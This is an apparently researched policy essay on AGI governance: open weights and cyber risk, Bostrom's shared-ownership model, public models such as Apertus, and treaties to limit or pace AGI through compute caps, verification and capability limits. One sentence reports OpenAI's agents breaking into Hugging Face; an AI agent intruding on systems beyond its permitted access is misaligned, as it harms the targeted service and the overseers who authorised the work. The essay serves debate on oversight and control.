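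Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, emphasises that an attack through a malicious website still requires the attacker to get people to visit it. Weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Anthropic's Mythos model had been released in April. He thought GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos, and he saw little sign of new harm more than a month after its release. Companies then disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". On 30 October he still largely held his view but was nervous about it. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and Mythos scored 165 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so his comparison is inexact.

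Lambert expects the software industry will have to change how it works, at considerable cost, but he thinks people are good at fixing urgent problems. According to AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. It is still uncertain whether defenders can keep up with the present open models, and this will depend partly on how many organisations follow this advice. A ban on open weights would not necessarily stop attackers, since some might get access to closed models instead.

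Biological weapons are a harder case, as Bengio's example of a secretly developed pathogen suggests. A software company can send out a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best.

Repressive governments can download open models too. The county police in Gansu who described a DeepSeek platform in 2025 were using a model whose weights are public. Anthropic could disrupt a suspected Chinese operation that misused Claude, but DeepSeek couldn't cut off a police force that had its own copy. A fully open-source licence also couldn't contain Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, because one of the ten conditions of the Open Source Initiative's definition, which Mozilla lists, forbids discrimination against any field of use.

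### Shares in AGI for everyone

A company could instead sell shares in its AI to everyone while keeping the weights secret. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that AGI should come from one or more companies that people all over the world can invest in, under rules set by the host government.

In his fullest example, a single American company called AGI Corp sells shares on the stock market. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, can buy shares, perhaps up to 20% of the company for any one country. Ideally, charities that work for all of humanity would also own a significant part.

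The US government then has to convince investors that it won't take the company from them. It promises not to nationalise AGI Corp, impose punitive taxes on it or make foreigners sell their shares, and writes these promises into laws and treaties if possible. AGI Corp also places some data centres abroad, where the United States can't easily seize them. Other countries might hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres. Each country would regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would stop if, for example, two thirds of the countries withheld theirs.

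The government would still regulate AGI Corp. It could ban unsafe products or halt the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. It might also subsidise AGI Corp, let it buy its competitors and limit their access to chips. Bostrom doesn't say whether one company or several would be better. A single leader would have more time for safety work, but a coup would be easier without competing suppliers.

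The plan relies on self-interest. Powerful people who own shares have a reason to protect the company from a government that wants to seize it, and a country that owns part of the leading project has less reason to sabotage or race against it. Bostrom admits this isn't currently enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects. The United States might refuse to sell them the resulting AI, and their shares would not protect them from its military uses.

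Company law already exists, whereas governments might need years to negotiate a new international organisation. In June 2025, Bostrom thought the industry already roughly resembled his model, and Anthropic's share offering has since brought the industry closer to it.

### What shareholders would control

A share in AGI Corp might not give its owner any control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the company might give the 1,000-vote shares to its founders. If the founders held a thousandth of all the shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 100 votes for every 99.9 held by others, so they would win every vote. Bostrom uses these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely. But founders usually want to keep control, and he notes that a few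 people already hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta.

Votes can be concentrated even without special shares. Three investment firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500, mostly on behalf of other people.

The poorest people would own no shares. The richest 1% have almost half of the world's wealth, and most people have no savings to invest in AI. Bostrom replies that realistic alternatives would leave out even more people, since an American national project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He estimates a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and a value close to 1 means one person owns everything.

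That is a small difference, and it depends on treating shares and citizenship as the same kind of stake. An American without savings would have a vote in the national project but no share in AGI Corp. A farmer in Malawi would probably have neither, unless a government or charity bought shares for the poor, as Bostrom suggests.

Many shareholders would also put profit first. If a police force offered AGI Corp a lucrative contract to track protesters, investors in other countries might approve of it or never hear about it. Bostrom's model would not necessarily help a company that wanted to refuse, either. He expects the host government to want full access to the most capable AI, and his plan leaves that government the power to compel priority orders under the Defense Production Act. Hegseth threatened to use that Act against Anthropic. Protection from nationalisation would make it harder for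 a president to take AGI Corp from its owners, but also harder for an elected government to take AGI away from owners who abused it.

### Public ownership and the Swiss model

Some people argue that AGI should belong to the public because developers train it on what humanity has written. A government could act on this by owning the strongest AI and deciding who uses it, or by paying for a model and giving it away.

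Government ownership would give AGI to an institution that already has police and prisons. Voters would have some control, but only if they knew what the project was doing. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Truman, then vice president, did not learn of it until after Roosevelt's death.

Several governments could own a project together, as they do with CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another precedent is Intelsat, a satellite consortium whose member countries had votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the system and used it. Joint ownership would make it harder for one government to turn AGI on its citizens. But Bostrom expects such projects to take a long time to set up, and he thinks a laboratory with staff from all over the world would struggle to prevent theft. Countries could still build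 their own AGI, much as the Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat with their own network, Intersputnik.

Switzerland paid for a national model, Apertus, which a public consortium including the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL published in September 2025. According to Mozilla, the consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Because the training data is public, outsiders can search it for signs of a hidden loyalty, which they couldn't do if only the weights were open. Searching the training data was the method that worked best for Lamerton and Roger's auditors.

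Apertus had at most 70 billion parameters at its release, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. A school or a court can use such a model without depending on a company, but the model does not restrain the owners of much stronger AI. A public consortium with a far larger budget might reach the frontier, but it would then have to decide whether to release its model openly, which would give attackers the same abilities.

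Public and community projects can also serve people whom companies ignore. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori-language speech models under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them.

### Which abuses each remedy would prevent

Open weights protect people best against manipulation and monopoly. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can compare its answers with those of a model that its owner can't secretly change. Open weights are much less useful against surveillance or an automated army. A protester's copy of a model can't switch off the government's cameras or command its robots, and the police can use the same model to identify the protester.

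Shared ownership mainly addresses economic dispossession. People whose jobs disappear could live partly on dividends, but only if they own enough shares or their government taxes the profits and spends the money on them. Broad ownership could also make it harder for a company's leader to capture the state, if the other shareholders have enough votes to dismiss them. It would not stop a government from using AI it had lawfully bought.

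If officials used a fully public model to make decisions about citizens, a person who lost a benefit could ask an independent expert to examine it, which would make hidden loyalties and careless errors easier to expose. Publishing the model would not stop repression that the government openly intends, because the officials responsible would have nothing to hide.

None of these remedies removes the need to build AGI safely. Someone has to develop AGI before anyone can share it, so a group that hurries to build an open AGI before a company builds a closed one adds to the race like any other competitor. Publishing the weights would also make a later agreement to stop using or improving the system unenforceable, since the parties could not find every copy.

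## Agreements to limit or halt AGI development

An international agreement could keep anyone from building AGI, but premise 1 of the argument for building first implies that no such agreement would work. Amodei takes this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the idea that any future for AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. To judge between them, it helps to look at what a particular agreement would forbid and how anyone would notice a violation.

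### Why chips are the usual point of control

Developing frontier AI takes researchers, data, algorithms and computing power. A researcher can memorise an algorithm and copy a trained model onto a few disks, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. These chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and running them in large numbers uses enough electricity to be noticeable.

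A treaty that limits computing power can also set the limit before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. Such limits are usually stated in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. With the same methods, more operations generally produce a more capable model. A limit on capability would depend on tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

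### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a proposed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. It would also stop development before it reaches AGI that could automate AI research, because such an AGI might quickly produce superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition with other countries and be the first members of its executive council.

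The rules for new training runs depend on their size:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit on training that Scher and colleagues propose is low enough to bar anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they expect negotiators to revise the number.

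To enforce the limit, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Its members would use sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption data, intelligence work, whistleblower reports and inspections of suspicious sites, and would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access, though tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips might later replace some inspections.

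If 16 unmonitored chips each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, together they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory or a university department could therefore train modest models without asking for permission, but it would need a long time to train one large enough to break the ban.

The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. Monitors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. The ban would exempt AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars.

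The coalition would first use diplomacy, sanctions and a ban on AI chip sales against countries that violate the treaty or refuse to join. If those failed, members could disrupt a country's project by other means, after a process for settling disputes that should make such action rare. The draft does not rule out force, and it calls a superintelligence built by any country outside the treaty "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". This enforcement plan resembles the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, but it adds agreed limits and inspections, so a government would be less likely to bomb a data centre because of a misunderstanding.

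Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding the stricter ones in stages.

### How cheaper training erodes a limit

The treaty's limits on computing power would not stay effective without its ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years developers could do with 10²² operations what had taken 10²⁴, so a model that once required a forbidden training run would no longer need approval. The 16 unmonitored chips could train it in about a week instead of two years.

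Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Governments could lower their limits to keep pace with gradual improvement, but a jump might come without warning.

The factor-of-three estimate comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If much of that speedup comes from more efficient training, a fixed limit now loses its effect sooner than it would have in 2025.

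Scher and colleagues wrote that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that once a model could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them, which would require more invasive inspections. Since AI already does a good part of Anthropic's research with little supervision, a treaty signed now would probably need at least some of the controls that their draft was designed to avoid.

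### Secret projects and open defection

A government would find a larger forbidden project harder to hide. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take a year on 32 chips, which would fit in one room and be very hard to find. A run a thousand times larger would take a year on 32,000 chips, cost about a billion dollars in hardware at 2025 prices, and use tens of megawatts of electricity. Inspectors would miss some small violations but have a much better chance of finding a project large enough to overtake the existing frontier, as long as the research ban kept small projects from becoming more powerful.

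In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) are cautiously optimistic about detecting violations. They describe six largely independent methods, which rely on security features inside chips, separate devices attached to the chips, or people, such as whistleblowers. If six fully independent methods each had only a one in three chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it about 91% of the time. But many of the devices either don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined government. The estimate would also be too high if the same trick defeated several methods at once.

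Scher and colleagues don't think governments could rely on voluntary declarations, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Each would therefore verify the other independently as well as through the coalition. Katzke and Futerman argue that such checks could be quite imperfect and still be enough, unless the two governments feared losing to each other more than they feared catastrophe.

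Detecting violations would not stop a government from openly leaving the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Because the treaty would let countries keep their chips, a country that left could quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would force a defector to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding, but everyone would lose today's AI services. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on verification and the threat of enforcement, which makes the treaty more acceptable but would require the coalition to react to a withdrawal within months.

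Smaller agreements would delay AGI less. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The six-month estimate may already be too high, since the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind in December 2026.

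### Barring AGI but keeping tools

A halt can also be based on the kind of AI, not only its size. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent in one field but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can do little except drive. Aguirre would encourage such tools and bar systems that combine all three properties at a high level.

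He would enforce this partly with caps of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system. The training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's limit, so it would allow much more powerful tools, but also more dangerous mistakes. Developers whose systems came close to combining the three properties would be liable for the harm they caused, even without proof of negligence. A company might then decide that a narrower product was a better investment.

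Companies now sell agents that combine all three properties to a considerable degree. A coding agent that works alone for a day on an unfamiliar problem is useful because it combines them. In early 2025 Aguirre could present his line as a limit on future systems, but a government that drew it today would have to restrict products that many businesses rely on. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by leaving existing models in use, but this also leaves their dangers in place.

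Neither plan would do much about present repression. Chinese police could keep using face recognition against protesters under either one, because it is a narrow tool rather than AGI. A halt would, however, protect the public from the much greater power that AGI could give a government.

### The slowdown plans of 2026

The 2026 proposals from people inside AI companies are much milder than either of these. In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees signed it. They wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, which helps explain why senior executives could sign, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,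 OpenAI, and Meta*.

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for a slowdown. Under his plan, companies would give evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of development, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls on chips. In November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and would let the government block risky training. He also wants companies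 to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one, to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei, its chief executive, says the wait may grow, and that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately improving its successor. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The Straits Times reports that no incident caused the postponement. The postponement is better evidence of caution than a promise, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race. But the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei thinks the law should require.

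*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waiting periods in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. These results come from one model of a process nobody has observed, but the reason for the small effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

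In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the plan hopelessly weak. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. He thinks the driver should stop. The comparison fits if any unsafe superintelligence would be fatal. But if the risk rises gradually with the speed of development, spending a few months on security could still reduce it.

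A limit on the computing power used to improve AI during a pause would give developers an incentive to call that work something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that would sometimes count harmless work as capabilities research, because failing to count work that speeds up progress would be worse. A definition that covered everything an AI company does would be the hardest to evade, but it would also restrict safety research and access for outsiders.

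### Limits on capability

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The proposal would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't specify where that limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

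For a yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns the probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *pₙ* to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, then

loss = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that today's models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, so perplexity tracks the main source of progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores even though they help its competitors judge where it stands.

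A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on computing power because it still applies when better algorithms let a developer reach the same perplexity with fewer operations. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than computing power, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

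Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls the score an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Developers measure the score after pretraining, when a model learns from text, and before reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve scientific problems and write code. The score therefore misses much of what makes a finished model capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the score, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

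The last objection is especially serious because it applies even to companies that obey the rule. A developer that had reached the limit could stop improving its text prediction and spend the saved computing power on reinforcement learning, which might make its model far more capable without changing its official score. Several measures together would be harder to evade, and Pachocki also wanted limits based on more than perplexity. But outsiders would have to calculate the scores on text that the developers hadn't seen, which again requires access to unreleased models.

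### Lost benefits, capture and antitrust

Amodei's strongest reason for not stopping comes from the death of his father, whose disease became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a halt lasting decades would leave many people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up benefits, but they would keep existing models and allow specialised AI for medicine. Nobody knows how many of the cures need AGI. A government has much less reason to hurry if it expects most of them to come from narrower tools, or thinks there is a real chance that AGI would lead to extinction.

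Critics also complain that the companies want rules for their own advantage. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Karpf favours regulation but is also suspicious, because Amodei proposed slowing the race when his own company was winning it.

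This suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company can afford auditors more easily than a small one, and slowing everyone down may preserve its lead. But a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier hurts the leader most, since competitors can catch up during the wait. The suspicion applies even less to MIRI's treaty, which would stop every frontier developer from training its next large model. Any such rule can be fairly judged by who would lose money under it, and by whether independent officials rather than the companies would decide what counts as safe.

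Companies that coordinate a slowdown without a law also risk antitrust suits. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Antitrust law exists because companies that agree to produce less usually do so to raise prices, and customers can't easily tell whether a slowdown is for safety or profit.

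In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The antitrust problem largely disappears if Congress sets the limits, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other. Pachocki's proposal that each developer adopt the common limits individually may also be legally safer than a contract between them, though a court might still ask whether they had coordinated.

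### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. In a Gallup survey from the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

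The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a halt, so it has an interest in the result, but the Gallup survey supports the same conclusion. Neither survey measures support for a particular treaty. People who want proof of safety may still object to inspectors in data centres, limits on research or the threat of force against another country. Both surveys also predate the incidents and resignations of 2026. The surveys are still some evidence against the claim that voters would never accept a slowdown, and politicians who want one have more public support than the race between companies suggests.

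### Could the enforcers turn on the public?

Enforcing an agreement to limit or halt AGI development requires information about who owns chips, access to data centres, surveillance of researchers and the power to punish violators. A government could use these powers against journalists, opponents or any company it disliked. It could also forbid everyone else to build AGI in the name of safety and then build one itself. This might create the same monopoly that leads some people to support building AGI first.

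Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse their treaty, but they think the present course is much more likely to concentrate power. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, they expect between one and ten people to control it, whereas under the treaty nobody would have one. This is a strong reply as long as the halt works, because inspectors without AGI would have only ordinary human powers. They could refuse orders or talk to newspapers, and people could challenge them in court and win.

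How much surveillance the treaty needs depends on how well the research ban works. While training is expensive, inspectors can concentrate on large collections of chips and a few tens of thousands of specialists, so most people would never meet an inspector. But if better algorithms eventually made dangerous training possible on home computers, governments would have to monitor those too or give up enforcing the halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and say it would be morally undesirable. A halt that started after training had become cheap would therefore threaten ordinary people's freedom much more than one that started early.

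A treaty limiting AGI development would immediately reduce researchers' freedom. States already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the boundaries of AI research are less clear. An official could claim that a scientist's work on auditing government software contributes to forbidden algorithms. Courts in a democracy might correct this, but a researcher in China would have little protection, and the treaty would give the authorities there an internationally approved reason to watch researchers.

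The risk that the enforcer keeps AGI for itself depends on how the agreement is designed. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, while its member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else. The consortium could stop a race and share its results among members. But it would also give the same countries both the strongest AI and the power to suppress competitors, and countries outside it would have to hope that its members stayed honest.

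MIRI's treaty would at first separate enforcing the halt from developing AI, since its inspectors would check chips, not train models. However, one possible condition for ending the halt is a globally monitored AI project, which could become a consortium that does both. The chips would also remain in their host countries, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. An American president who decided to leave the treaty could order the owners of the monitored data centres to begin training, and countries that had given up their chips would be unable to compete.

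Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several governments as safeguards. The rivalry between the United States and China would help, because each would watch for signs that the other was abusing the system to build AGI. It would protect citizens of either country less, since the two governments could agree to ignore each other's domestic repression. It would also do little to protect other countries that had no seat on the executive council but could face sanctions or worse. Baker and colleagues also say verification needs guardrails against abuse and concentrated power, so equipment that monitors chip use should reveal as little as possible about the users.

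The inspectorate should have no frontier models and no large stock of chips for training. Keeping it separate from developers would do little to hinder inspections, because inspectors don't need to own an AGI to count chips. Courts should have to approve intrusive searches, and inspection results should go to several countries at once so that no one government can suppress them.

The earlier numbers can show how much depends on these safeguards. Racing carried a total risk of 0.303. If an agreement fails and the rival certainly gets AGI, the risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.37. Let *q* be the chance that the agreement holds and *m* the chance that, if it does, its enforcers gravely misuse their power. The risk of choosing an agreement is then

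*q*·*m* + (1 − *q*) × 0.37

The agreement is safer than racing if its chance of holding is above about 21% when *m* is 0.05, or about 39% when *m* is 0.2. If *m* is above 0.303, racing is safer even if the agreement is certain to hold. This illustration leaves out the chance of losing control while the agreement holds and the benefits that a halt would delay. It also treats an enforcer's abuse as at least as harmful as a rival's misuse of AGI, which probably overstates the harm an inspectorate without its own AGI could do.

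The enforcers' greatest power may be deciding when to end a halt, because whoever decides that AGI is safe may also decide who builds it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for both broad scientific consensus and strong public support before anyone develops superintelligence. MIRI's draft sets scientific conditions for lifting its restrictions and lets leaders add others, such as a solution to concentrated power. But it would leave these decisions to a council that starts with two governments, only one of which is elected.
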